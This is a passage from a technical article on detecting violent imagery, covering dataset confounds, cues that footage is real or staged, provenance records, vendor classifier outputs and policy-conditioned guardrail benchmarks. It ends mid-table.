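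Their remedy was to make the game footage harder to distinguish from reality. An encoder first turns each short stretch of video into a list of numbers, called features. One small network, the adaptor, alters the features of the game footage, and a second network scores how much the result resembles features from real surveillance video. If $x$ is a set of game features, $G(x)$ its altered version and $D$ the second network's score, the adaptor trains to minimise

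$$L = -\mathbb{E}[D(G(x))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many stretches of video. The loss falls as the altered features score higher, so the adaptor gradually removes whatever made them look like a game. With its help, all five detectors did better than they had on real footage alone, by between 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points. The test used only 56 videos, so the smaller gains may not mean much.

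That adaptor suits a security camera, which will never film a video game. It would be a mistake on a platform because it erases differences that could show a moderator that a shooting took place in a game. The dataset could still be useful to a platform if engineers labeled its videos separately and left the features unchanged.

The following table compares the datasets by the source of their clips and by whether the violence happened.

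| Dataset | Violent clips | Non-violent clips | Did the violence happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies Fight | Action films | Other datasets of human actions | No |
| Hockey Fight | Professional hockey games | The same | Yes, during play |
| RWF-2000 | Surveillance video from YouTube | The same | Presumably |
| Surveillance Camera Fight (Aktı and colleagues) | Surveillance video from YouTube | YouTube and two other datasets | Presumably |
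| XD-Violence | Films and YouTube | The same | Sometimes, but the labels don't say |
| AIRTLab | Amateur actors in a room | The same | No |
| Bus Violence | Ten actors on a bus | The same | No |
| GTA-Crime | Video game | The same | No |

The fights in the YouTube collections are presumably real, but the only evidence is the uploader's title, the look of the footage and the judgement of whoever sorted the clips.

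Combining the datasets, with every RWF-2000 clip labelled real and every AIRTLab clip labelled acted, would give a model many cues that are easier to learn than acting. For example, all of AIRTLab was filmed in high definition in a single room, while RWF-2000 has many locations and a wide range of picture quality, so the model could score close to 100% by recognising the room.

### From street fights to a bus

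Ciampi and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on other fights would work on their bus clips. They trained six types of neural network separately on three datasets of fights from fixed cameras: Surveillance Camera Fight, RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations, which has 2,000 clips. They gave the networks either the colour frames or only the differences between successive frames. Half of the bus clips are labelled "violent", so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each training set, where each network's result is an average of five runs.

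| Training set | Accuracy on the bus | Violent clips missed | Non-violent clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 52–76% | 42–89% | 3–23% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 52–65% | 38–83% | 3–43% |
| RWF-2000 | 50–59% | 83–99% | 0.3–3% |

The networks trained on RWF-2000 raised almost no false alarms because they labeled nearly every clip harmless. False alarms were also fairly easy to avoid on this test, since its non-violent clips contain nothing like the hugs and high fives in AIRTLab.

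The share of violent clips missed understates how well the networks could tell violent clips from harmless ones. One network trained on RWF-2000 missed 83% of the violent clips, yet its AUC was 0.78, which means it usually gave a violent clip a higher score than a harmless one. Most of the violent clips still scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but no threshold would have made the detector reliable, since even the best AUC in the experiment was about 0.90.

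The experiment can't show that detectors trained on real fights can distinguish acted violence from real violence, because the training and test clips differ in several ways. The violence changed from apparently real to acted, the setting changed from streets and shops filmed by fixed cameras to a moving bus, and the violent class expanded to include damage to the bus. Ciampi and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to changing light, difficult camera angles and poor picture quality, and don't discuss acting. Separating these causes would require clips of acted fights from ordinary street cameras, or of real fights on buses.

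### What an F1 of 0.968 measures

Newer systems can do very well on XD-Violence without training on it. Mokhtari and colleagues used 799 test clips, 499 violent and 300 normal. On these clips, Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose multimodal model that handles both audio and video, reached an F1 of 0.968 and an AUC of 0.997.

Mokhtari and colleagues mainly studied how to combine several specialised programs. One program described the picture every four seconds, and others detected objects, tagged sounds and transcribed speech. A language model then made the decision. When it received all the findings as a plain list in time order, it scored an F1 of 0.967, almost equal to Qwen3-Omni. More elaborate arrangements scored lower, at 0.930 when the programs exchanged messages and 0.935 when the language model had to search a network of linked findings. The plain list took about three times as much computing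 time as Qwen3-Omni, but it let the researchers check which findings a decision depended on.

Prompts can mislead a system even when nobody trains it, and the researchers found two false cues that their own prompts had created. They had asked the program that wrote descriptions to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them, but it ended 91% of its descriptions by saying that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. The program that looked for spoken threats used a definition that also covered orders, so it marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. A narrower definition reduced that to 129.

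Two people, an author of the study and a newcomer to the work, then checked whether the dataset's labels were a sensible standard. They judged 120 of the clips between them, including 30 that both judged. They were asked to treat every clip as real footage from a monitored place, even if it obviously came from a film, and to say whether a security operator would need to look at it. Among the clips each could decide on, the author matched the labels on 95 of 97 and the newcomer on all 48. They disagreed on one of the 30 shared clips. Both were unsure about a clip of a dead whale bursting while someone cut it open, which the dataset labels as a violent explosion.

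Qwen3-Omni also had to classify clips without regard to whether they were staged, so its F1 of 0.968 measures agreement with the dataset on whether a clip shows violence or danger. The score is strong evidence that a current model can recognise fights, shootings, riots, crashes and explosions across films, web videos and news. The evidence is much weaker for abuse, which is the main label on only eight clips. Mokhtari and colleagues note that most of the clips the annotators saw were clear-cut.

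The score doesn't measure how well the same model would find real harm. About half of the test clips come from films. Suppose that 250 of the 499 violent clips show real events and the rest are fiction. A detector that agreed with every label would find all 250, but about half of its flags would be wrong if the task were to find real harm. Its precision would be about 0.50 and its F1 about 0.67. The model may still be able to tell fiction from reality, but nobody asked it to, and the dataset has no labels for checking whether it can.

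### Models that read the scene instead of the action

Like violence detectors, networks trained to recognize other human actions can classify an event by its surroundings. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) demonstrated this with Kinetics, a standard dataset of 400 kinds of human action. They covered every person in the training videos with a grey patch and trained a network on what was left. Tested on normal videos, it identified 65.7% of the actions, compared with 74.5% for a network trained with the people visible. Hiding people improved accuracy for some actions. For driving a tractor, it rose from 68.1% to 76.6%, presumably because the tractor was enough to identify the action.

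To remove those clues, they collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming actions from 50 of the Kinetics categories. In some, a performer plays a violin that isn't there. In others, the setting is misleading, as when footballers on a pitch act out a game of bowling. The leading networks of the time did poorly, and labelled the bowling as shooting at goal. Networks that used the body's position and movement were less easily misled.

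Multimodal models had the same weakness in a more controlled test. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded two actors with motion capture and transferred 86 performances to an animated character, so they could change the background while keeping the movement identical. Models and people chose the action in each clip from four options.

| Background | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
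|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 52.3% |
| Suits the action, such as a basketball court for a shot | 98.5% | 68.6% |
| Misleading, such as a living room | 99.2% | 37.2% |

Of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash did best on footage without a background. All six were nearly perfect on ordinary footage of the same actions with the usual objects and places. When Cho and colleagues had Gemini describe the footage before answering, about 80% of its failures began with a wrong description of the movement. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

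The finding matters for acted violence because a performance often takes place in a setting that doesn't match the act. A model that relies on the setting may mistake a rehearsed knife fight in an alley for an attack, and a real assault in a boxing gym for training. It may also miss an accident that injures a stunt performer on a film set.

Telling a model to ignore the background has helped only a little. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports that an instruction to consider only the person reduced errors caused by the background by 4.75% in GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. When another model searched for a better instruction, the reduction rose to as much as 9.85%. *MASH-VLM* (2025) proposes changing the model instead, so that it represents what a place looks like separately from what happens there over time.

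*MoHallBench* (2026) offers a way to choose test questions that will expose the habit. It measures how strongly a scene suggests an action with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the action occurs in that scene with how often it occurs overall:

$$\text{PMI}(a, s) = \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

A value of zero means that scene $s$ gives no information about action $a$, and a positive value means that the action is more likely in that scene. The benchmark then includes a likely but absent action among the answer choices, along with the true one. The same formula can describe a confound in a violence dataset. Half the clips in Movies Fight are fights. If every clip from an action film is a fight, the value for films and fights is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, the highest possible in a dataset with equal classes. XD-Violence lowers that value by taking both violent and nonviolent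 clips from the same films.

Something-Something, another dataset of human actions, comes closer to the distinction between real and staged events that moderators have to make. Xie et al. (2018) contrast it with Kinetics because it tests physical interactions between hands and objects instead of broad activities. Some of its categories show people pretending to do something, such as pick up an object, and others show them actually doing it. The hand and object can look the same in both cases, so a model has to detect whether the object was actually lifted.

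None of the violence datasets described here pairs a real attack with a matching acted one, such as two stabbings filmed on the same street with the same camera and lighting. Researchers could create pairs by filming acted versions of existing videos of real attacks, but there are few such videos to work from. Kim and colleagues counted only 50 videos of life-threatening violence in UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of 1,900 surveillance videos.

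## Evidence that footage is real or performed

Even with perfectly matched training pairs, a program couldn't always tell whether an attack on video is real. Suppose a passer-by filmed a stabbing, and a stunt team later re-enacted it on the same street so precisely that the two recordings were identical. A program given only the recordings would score both the same, so it would be wrong about one of them. A human viewer would do no better. In practice the match needn't be exact, because small screens and compression hide much of the detail.

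This argument rules out certainty based on the recording alone, because performers could produce the same features. A moderator also needs to know how often they do. If a feature appears much more often in real footage than in performances, finding it makes real harm more likely.

### How a cue changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let $c$ be a cue, such as a camera that swings towards the violence a moment too late, and let "performed" stand for every kind of depicted harm, including games and AI video. Then

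$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid c)}{P(\text{performed} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{performed})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{real})}{P(c \mid \text{performed})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks for the cue. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the cue is in real footage than in performed footage. If real and performed events produce a recording equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1 and watching it does not change the odds.

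In an invented example, one in ten of the bloody clips that reach a platform shows real harm, and a cue appears in 60% of the real clips and 15% of the others. Because the cue is four times as likely to appear in real footage, finding it raises the odds that a clip is real from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to 31%. During an attack, when witnesses are uploading what they have just filmed, half of the bloody clips might be real. The same cue would then raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability from 50% to 80%.

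The cue is missing from 40% of the real clips and 85% of the others, so its absence lowers the probability that a clip is real from 10% to about 5%. A moderator who starts at odds of 1 to 9 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to be 90% sure that a clip is real, compared with a ratio of 9 when starting from even odds.

Evidence that footage is real or performed can come from the clip itself, from information attached to it, or from outside it. The person who made the clip controls most of what is in it, and the person who uploaded it controls most of the attached information, but neither has much control over what other people saw and filmed.

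### Inside the clip

Many visual cues come from the way film crews work.

| Cue | Why it helps | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts | One punch seen from two angles suggests several cameras or several takes | News editors join witnesses' videos together, and some horror films imitate a single phone recording |
| Camera movement | A witness often turns the camera late, while a crew knows where the blow will land | Security cameras don't move, and a film-maker can shake a camera on purpose |
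| Lighting | Crews light a scene so that viewers can see the actors' faces | News crews bring lights too, and student film-makers may have none |
| Music | A film scene often has a score | Uploaders add songs to real footage |
| Wounds | Blood may appear between shots, or a wound may not move with the skin | Compression hides the flaws, and some real injuries barely bleed |

These cues mostly show how someone made the recording, so they can't rule out a real injury on a film set.

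If the delay between a gunshot's flash and its bang fits the distance to the camera, that is some evidence that the shot was real. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a phone 170 metres from a gunman records the bang half a second after the flash. Film editors usually put the two together because audiences expect it. But an editor can add a delay, and at close range the delay is too short to measure.

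Violent sounds are weak evidence that footage is real, because film sound editors routinely add convincing gunshots. Mokhtari and colleagues found that sound often helps people and software notice violence. Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, in *CNN-based Audio Event Recognition for Automated Violence Classification and Rating*, built a detector to help Amazon set age ratings for Prime Video. Gunfire and explosions were among its best signs that a title contained violence, while musical instruments were a sign that it did not. For a moderator deciding whether violence is real, music still suggests that it isn't, but gunfire is little help, since action films are full of it.

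### Faces in pain

Faces and voices seem more promising, because an actor has to imitate reactions that a victim can't help. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) describes the best-known test of this idea, by Marian Bartlett and three colleagues. They filmed volunteers holding an arm in ice water or pretending to be in pain, and in two experiments 205 people judged whether the pain was real.

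*Decoding Fake Pain*, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), reports that when viewers in the first experiment judged whether pain was real or fake, they were right 51% of the time, about what they would have got by guessing. In the second, researchers trained viewers by showing them pairs of clips of the same person and telling them which was fake, but accuracy rose only to about 55%. A computer system that measured facial movements and learned their patterns was right 85% of the time.

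UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* explains that real and faked expressions differed in timing, and that no single muscle distinguished them. The most useful sign was the movement of the mouth, which the fakers opened and closed too regularly.

*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, shows in more detail how such a system works. The researchers filmed 26 students for a minute at a time. The students first kept a forearm in mild water, then faked pain in mild water, and finally kept the arm in water at about 3°C. Twenty detectors measured movements such as a lowered brow or a wrinkled nose in every frame. A second program used those measurements to learn to tell faked pain from real pain. The researchers always trained it on 25 students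 and tested it on the one left out.

When the second program used summaries such as the median and range of each movement, its AUC was 0.72. After the researchers had it use the number, length and strength of separate bursts of movement, it was given pairs of real and faked videos and correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. The 170 untrained viewers scored 49%, but they had the harder job of judging each video separately. The order of filming may also have helped the program, because every student faked pain before feeling it and other things could have changed during the session, such as boredom or familiarity with the camera. Littlewort and colleagues also filmed a group in the opposite order but left it for a later paper.

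The 85% and 88% results have little independent support. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, found only a few studies that tried to separate real from faked pain, and the only two whose accuracy it gives are the ones that produced these results. Other laboratories have also found that people are poor at telling real pain from posed pain. In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, Fernandes-Magalhaes, Carpio and colleagues (2022) recorded 68 people while a laser or a pressure device hurt them, and again while they posed pain. A total of 510 students judged the full set, shown as looping 0.8-second clips. They called the posed pain real 63% of the time, slightly more often than the real pain (56–57%).

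People may notice differences between real and faked pain even when they can't say which is which. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* (Zanelli, Lui and colleagues, 2025), 24 participants rated how expressive each face was and how much pain the person was in, without being asked which clips were fake. They rated faked pain as more expressive but real pain as more painful. However, the researchers had chosen clips on which three earlier judges gave consistent ratings, which may have made the difference clearer than it would be in ordinary footage.

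The conditions in these laboratories were very different from those of a street attack. The volunteers faced a camera in good light, and the fakers were amateurs without a director or a second take. Littlewort and colleagues' detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 for posed facial movements and 0.77 for spontaneous ones, partly because people who aren't posing move their heads and show weaker expressions. Katja Wiech, the pain researcher who wrote the IASP article, worried that such a system would misjudge people who express real pain in an unusual way. On a platform, these could include victims in shock, and an unconscious victim has no expression for the system to measure.

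### Acted and natural voices

Listeners did no better with screams than viewers had done with faces. Engelberg (2017), in *Listeners cannot discriminate acted from natural human screams*, played 136 people 72 screams, which lasted 1.2 seconds on average. Half came from films, television, advertisements and sound libraries, and half from unscripted television and YouTube videos in which the person didn't seem to be performing. Listeners were right 50.5% of the time, and none showed even moderate skill at telling the two kinds apart.

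Some of the "natural" screams in this experiment came from people riding a rollercoaster or opening a present, so "natural" didn't mean that anyone was hurt. Even a perfect detector of natural screams would flag these, and a moderator would still have to find out what caused the scream.

Other sounds are easier to judge. In *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (Anikin and Lima, 2018), 154 listeners judged whether 278 wordless sounds, half of them acted, were authentic. They were right 65% of the time overall and beat chance for all eight emotions tested, including fear and pain. They may have relied partly on differences in recording, since the acted sounds came from existing research collections. *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* also found that participants rated acted laughs and cries as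 less authentic than spontaneous ones.

Speech falls somewhere in between. In *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015) took 80 short fragments from German radio interviews in which people were angry, afraid, sad or happy. Trained actors and people with no professional training re-enacted the same passages. The 128 listeners heard fragments of about two seconds whose words gave no hint of the emotion, and were right 59.8% of the time.

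Listeners recognised 57.5% of the actors' fragments as acted, but only 49.1% of the untrained speakers'. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that stage training affects how actors articulate words. If the same holds on video, a hoax by amateurs might sound more natural than a scene from a professional film. *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* found that listeners in three cultures, not just Germans, had difficulty telling acted speech from real speech.

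Some listeners may be much better than others. Engelberg cites a speech experiment by Aubergé and Cathiard in which 8 of 20 listeners scored between 67% and 90%, while the other 12 did no better than chance.

Software could measure the voice directly, but the signs of authenticity differ between kinds of sound. Anikin and Lima found that more variable pitch was a sign of authenticity in wordless cries. Jürgens and colleagues found the reverse in speech, where pitch varied by about 23 Hz in the real interviews and 31–33 Hz in the re-enactments, though reading from a script may account for some of the difference. A detector trained on speech could therefore mistake a real wordless cry for acting.

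The table uses the odds formula to make these results easier to compare. It starts from a 10% chance that the pain or emotion is real and shows the updated chance after a verdict of "real". Where a study gives only overall accuracy, the calculation assumes that judges made both kinds of error equally often.

| Judge and material | Real material called real | Faked material called real | Chance it is real after the verdict |
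|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, faces in pain (Bartlett and colleagues) | 85% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained viewers, the same faces | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| Viewers, 0.8-second pain clips (Fernandes-Magalhaes and colleagues) | 56–57% | 63% | 9% |
| Listeners, wordless sounds (Anikin and Lima) | 65% | 35% | 17% |
| Listeners, speech against trained actors (Jürgens and colleagues) | 73% | 43% | 16% |
| Listeners, speech against amateurs (Jürgens and colleagues) | 73% | 51% | 14% |
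| Listeners, screams (Engelberg) | 51% | 49% | 10% |

A person's judgement based on a second or two of a face or voice is therefore very weak evidence on its own. The computer's classification of faces would be useful if it remained accurate on ordinary footage, but even at its laboratory accuracy, a clip it classifies as real is more likely to be fake when real clips are rare.

### Attached to the clip

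Titles, descriptions and channel names are quick to check and often show whether footage is real or performed. A trailer on a film studio's verified channel is almost certainly fiction. Genre is also informative. Gupta and colleagues found that a model that used only genre identified 69% of the violent titles in Amazon's American test set, at a threshold where 90% of its flags were correct. Such labels are less reliable on an open platform than in a film service's own catalogue, which the service has no reason to mislabel. An uploader who wants to keep a real beating online may call it a short film.

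Matching software can identify a clip's source even when the uploader lies about it. The software reduces frames or sound to short codes, called fingerprints, that change little when someone compresses or resizes the video, and looks for similar codes in a library of known films and games. A long match with a feature film is strong evidence that the violence was acted, but the software has to check which part of the film matched, because documentaries and some dramas contain real archive footage. Finding no match is weak evidence that the footage is real, since no library covers student films, unreleased scenes, newly recorded gameplay or new AI videos.

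Engineers designed signed provenance records to be harder to fake than a caption. The main standard, C2PA, takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows it does three things:

1. It computes a hash of the picture or video, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
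2. It writes a record that contains the hash and facts such as the time of capture, the edits made or the use of an AI generator.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.

A platform can then recompute the hash and use the signer's public certificate to check the signature. If someone has changed the video without updating the record, the hashes won't match. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file contains a history of these edits.

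A provenance record describes a file's history, so it can be equally valid whether the camera filmed a murder or two actors performing one. Someone could also film a screen that is playing an AI-generated video. A record from a trusted camera therefore makes AI generation less likely but does little to distinguish a real stabbing from a staged one. A record that lists an AI generator is stronger evidence, because few people would attach one to genuine footage. However, someone might run a real video through an AI editing tool to discredit it.

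A missing provenance record is weak evidence that footage is fake, because many cameras don't make these records, some platforms remove them during upload, and a witness who fears reprisals may delete anything that could identify the phone. If moderators treated unsigned footage as fake, they would discard a lot of evidence from the people most at risk.

### Outside the clip

A real stabbing and a re-enactment of it can produce the same recording, but they leave different evidence elsewhere. Only the real one sends someone to hospital with a stab wound. Other passers-by may also have filmed it, and the police or a local newspaper may have a report. An investigator using this evidence has to establish that the attack happened and then that this clip shows it.

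The second step usually begins with checking where and when the footage was shot. Investigators compare buildings, road signs and shopfronts with maps and street photographs. If they know the location, they can estimate the time of day from shadows and use weather records to eliminate dates. A match doesn't rule out a performance, because film crews also work on real streets, and a documentary may shoot its reenactment at the scene of the crime. These checks are better at exposing old footage that someone has passed off as new, which still shows real harm, but from a different event.

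A second camera angle is much stronger evidence that footage is real if it comes from someone unconnected to the first uploader, since film crews also shoot from several angles. Suppose two people on opposite sides of the road post videos within minutes, and both show the same bus passing as the victim falls. To stage this, a hoaxer would need two cameras and two believable accounts, and nobody else on the street could have posted a video that contradicted them.

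All this takes time, and moderators have the least of it during a breaking attack, when reports are still few and confused. Some violence also leaves little outside evidence. A man who beats his partner or his dog at home may have the only recording, and no newspaper will have covered it. The lack of a news report is therefore a good reason to doubt an alleged explosion in a city centre, but almost no reason to doubt an alleged beating in a home.

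### Adding up the evidence

A moderator can multiply the ratios of two cues if the cues are independent, meaning that among real clips, and also among performed clips, having one cue doesn't make the other more likely. If each cue is four times as likely in real footage as in performed footage, the combined ratio is 16, which raises a 10% chance that a clip is real to 64%. Shaky movement and a grainy picture aren't independent, because both tend to come from filming on a phone at night. Once a moderator has counted the shaking, the grain adds little, and the correct estimate may be close to the 31% that one cue gives.

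News reports can cause the same mistake on a larger scale. Ten websites that embed one clip and repeat its caption count as one piece of evidence, because if the caption is false, all ten are wrong. A reporter who spoke to a witness adds new evidence.

The ratios also change as people learn to imitate the cues. In the invented example, a late swing of the camera appeared in 15% of performed clips. If hoaxers and AI video generators began to copy it and the share rose to 45%, the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.3. Finding the cue would then raise a 10% chance that a clip is real to only 13%, so engineers who had measured the ratio a year earlier would need to measure it again on recent clips.

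## Designing a classifier that applies a rule in context

A gaming site may allow a gory screenshot that a site for schoolchildren has to block, and a news archive may keep photographs of real deaths but ban all game violence. A classifier therefore has to combine facts about a picture with the site's rule. It can return one score for violence, return a separate output for each attribute, or take the rule as input along with the picture.

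### One score for violence

*Graphic Violence & Gore Detection* documents an older model from Sightengine, a company that sells moderation software. The model returns a single number for blood, wounds and similar imagery. Sightengine recommends a threshold of 0.5, which customers can adjust.

A single score takes little computation, and a platform can set one threshold for it and use it to order a review queue. It also suits rules about appearance, including much of the British duty to protect children from realistic violence.

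A single threshold on a gore score fails when the rule differs for fictional and real harm. Suppose a decapitation in a video game scores 0.95 and phone footage of a real beating scores 0.70. A gaming site wants to keep the decapitation and remove the beating, but any threshold low enough to flag the beating also flags the decapitation. A more accurate gore detector wouldn't help, because the game footage is gorier.

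A single score can also hide a distinction that the model has detected. Sightengine's *Violence Detection* describes a newer model that scores physical violence, firearm threats and combat sport separately, then reports the highest of the three as the overall probability of violence. In the sample output, a picture of a combat sport scores 0.95 for combat sport and 0.03 for physical violence. Its overall score is therefore 0.95, and a platform that used only that score would treat the picture like one of a street beating.

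### Separate outputs for separate attributes

Platforms can avoid that mistake by using the separate scores. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, another vendor's class list, describes a classifier with many "heads". Each head independently scores a picture for one thing, such as a gun or a corpse, so one picture can score highly on several. The customer's engineers write the rule as code that combines the scores. If the rule changes, they edit the code without changing the model.

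Both vendors mark animated harm, though Hive does so only in some heads. Neither can be relied on to mark harm that actors perform convincingly.

| Output | Animated or game harm | Convincing acted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hive, corpses | Separate class, "animated_corpse" | Same class as a real corpse |
| Hive, guns | Separate class, "animated_gun" | Realistic replicas count as guns |
| Hive, blood | "other_blood", along with animal and medical blood | Not specified |
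| Hive, fights and animal abuse | Counts as no fight or no abuse | Not specified |
| Hive, hanging and self-harm | Same class as a photograph | Not specified |
| Sightengine, gore | Separate type, "animated" | "real" |

Hive's class for human corpses explicitly includes bodies that actors and make-up artists create for films and television. Its blood head puts imitation blood in "other_blood" only if the blood is obviously fake, as on a Halloween costume. The same class covers animal slaughter, blood in test tubes and liquids that may not be blood. An engineer who treated "other_blood" as a sign that blood is fake would let real animal slaughter through.

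The outputs in Sightengine's *Gore & Disgusting content Detection* come closest to measuring whether the harm shown is real. Besides ten classes of gore, such as serious injury and corpse, the model scores a picture as "animated", "fake" or "real". But "real" only means that the picture is a photograph with no evidence of fakery, and the documentation warns that realistic film scenes will be scored as real. The "fake" type covers costumes, face filters and blood that is clearly fake from the context. Neither vendor's list makes clear how to classify a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a corpse.

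A gaming site could still use these outputs to block a picture if Sightengine's scores for "real" and "very bloody" were both above 0.5, and most game screenshots would stay up. Film stills would need other evidence, such as a title or a match with a known film, which engineers could add to the same code as another input.

A customer can only write rules about attributes that the vendor measures. Hive's head for fights excludes police brutality and executions, so a rule against all beatings would need another source for those. Its head for animal abuse covers visible mistreatment or injury, which a staged rescue of an uninjured kitten wouldn't show. Sightengine analyses video one frame at a time, at intervals of half a second or more, so it loses anything that depends on how a scene unfolds unless the customer adds it back.

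Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a rule blocks real gore unless it is news or sport, and the classifier gets each of the three attributes right 95% of the time, independently. It then gets all three right for only about 86% of pictures. Only some of the mistakes will change the verdict. Engineers can at least find out which attribute was wrong.

### A model that reads the rule

A policy-conditioned model takes a picture and the text of a rule as input and outputs whether the picture breaks that rule. A platform can then change the rule by editing its text, and can add an exemption even if no vendor has built an output for it.

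However, the text may have little effect on such a model's output. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested QwenGuard, a guardrail model trained on a fixed list of harms. Given a museum-style photograph of an antique revolver and a policy that allowed historical and educational displays of weapons, QwenGuard classified the photograph as unsafe because it showed a firearm.

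In July 2026, *PolicyShiftGuard* introduced PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. It has 2,000 test questions about 265 pictures, and each picture appears about seven or eight times with different policies. For 262 of the pictures, the right answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others, so a model can't do well just by recognising dangerous-looking pictures.

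The researchers didn't label each of those questions by hand. They first recorded attributes of each picture, such as whether it contains real graphic violence, fictional graphic violence, a combat sport or signs of being a news or historical record. Then they wrote each policy as a logical rule and computed the label:

$$z = f(A(x))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $A(x)$ is its list of attributes, $f$ is the rule for one policy, and $z$ is 1 if the policy blocks the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The attributes stay fixed when the policy changes, so anyone who disputes a label can check whether the mistake is in the attributes or in the rule.

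Each question includes seven policies, one each for violence, nudity, privacy and four other subjects. The right answer is "block" if the picture violates any of them.

### One game screenshot, five policies

A screenshot of one game character tearing another apart with bare hands has $R = 0$ for real graphic violence and $F = 1$ for fictional graphic violence. Every other attribute in the violence category is 0.

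The policy for gaming and creative platforms blocks real graphic violence unless fictional graphic violence is also present, which is written as $R$ AND NOT $F$. It has similar clauses for animal cruelty, extremist symbols, self-harm and the promotion of eating disorders. Since $R = 0$ and the other attributes are absent, $z = 0$ and the screenshot passes.

The strict policy for schools and children blocks any picture that contains an item on a long list, including real violence, fictional violence, combat sports, toy weapons and animals hunting in the wild. The screenshot has $F = 1$, so $z = 1$ and the policy blocks it.

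The table shows how all five of the benchmark's violence policies apply to that screenshot and three other invented pictures, none of which contains a weapon, an extremist symbol or self-harm.

| Policy | Game gore | News photo of bombing victims | Bleeding boxer | Real beating, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Pass | Pass | Pass | Block |
| Schools and children | Block | Block | Block | Block |
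| Journalism and archives | Block | Pass | Block | Block |
| Gaming and creative work | Pass | Block | Block | Block |
| Adults only, minimal rules | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The journalism and gaming policies require opposite decisions on both the game and the bombing, and no single violence score could reproduce those decisions.

Writing the rules as logic also exposes mistakes in them. The text of the gaming policy allows news records and combat sports, but the logical rule exempts neither. A model that followed the text and allowed the bombing photograph would be marked wrong, although a human moderator might well have allowed it too. The journalism policy has a similar conflict over the boxer.

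The gaming policy also has a loophole. None of the rule's clauses apply to content that includes fictional violence, and the text expressly allows real violence shown alongside fiction, such as a game screenshot laid over real footage. Someone could post a picture of an actual killing by adding gory game imagery to it.

A realistic still from a film is harder to handle, because the fictional attribute covers only obviously fake scenes. If annotators mistake the still for a photograph of real violence, the gaming policy blocks it, although the policy's text allows violence from films. If they recognise it as acted but don't consider it obviously fake, both attributes are 0 and even the policy for schools allows it. An attribute for convincing fiction would let the policies cover such stills, but annotators would still need a way to recognise them.

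### Scoring and training on pairs

Ordinary accuracy gives a model credit for answers it could have reached without reading the policy. If the benchmark shows one picture under three policies, two of which block it, a model that always answers "block" is right two times out of three.

The benchmark's paired score, which the researchers call the Policy Shift Score, gives that model nothing. It groups questions about the same picture and subject, then forms every pair in which one right answer is "block" and the other is "pass". A pair counts only if the model gets both answers right. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of pairs for one picture and subject, $y$ the right answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, the score for that group is

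$$s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all groups. In the example there are two such pairs, and the model that always blocks fails both. Tossing a coin would earn about 25 out of 100, so a score well below 25 means that a model usually gives the same answer under both policies.

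The researchers also used pairs to train a small guardrail of their own, PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages. They began with 3,000 questions and shuffled the order and numbering of the policies, so that the model couldn't learn, for example, that the second policy in the list was always the one about violence. Then they trained it on 1,908 matched pairs, each with the same picture under a policy that blocks it and a policy that passes it. If $s^+$ is the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy and $s^-$ its score under the passing policy, part of the training loss is

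$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-))$$

where $m$ is the gap that the researchers want between the two scores. With $m = 1$, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 give a loss of 0.8, even though the model leans towards "block" slightly more under the right policy. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of zero. The picture is identical in both questions, so the model can only widen the gap by using the policy.

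The pair loss made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 72.9 after the first stage and 76.9 after the second. Running the second stage on the same pairs without the pair loss lowered F1 to 59.2. Training the model to write out its reasoning before it answered also lowered F1, to 64.6.

### How well models follow the policy

Half the questions use 16 policies that also appeared in PolicyShiftGuard's training, and half use 12 new ones. The violence columns in the table give accuracy on the violence questions, 175 with the familiar policies and 169 with the new ones. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

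| | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score | Violence, familiar policies | Violence, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
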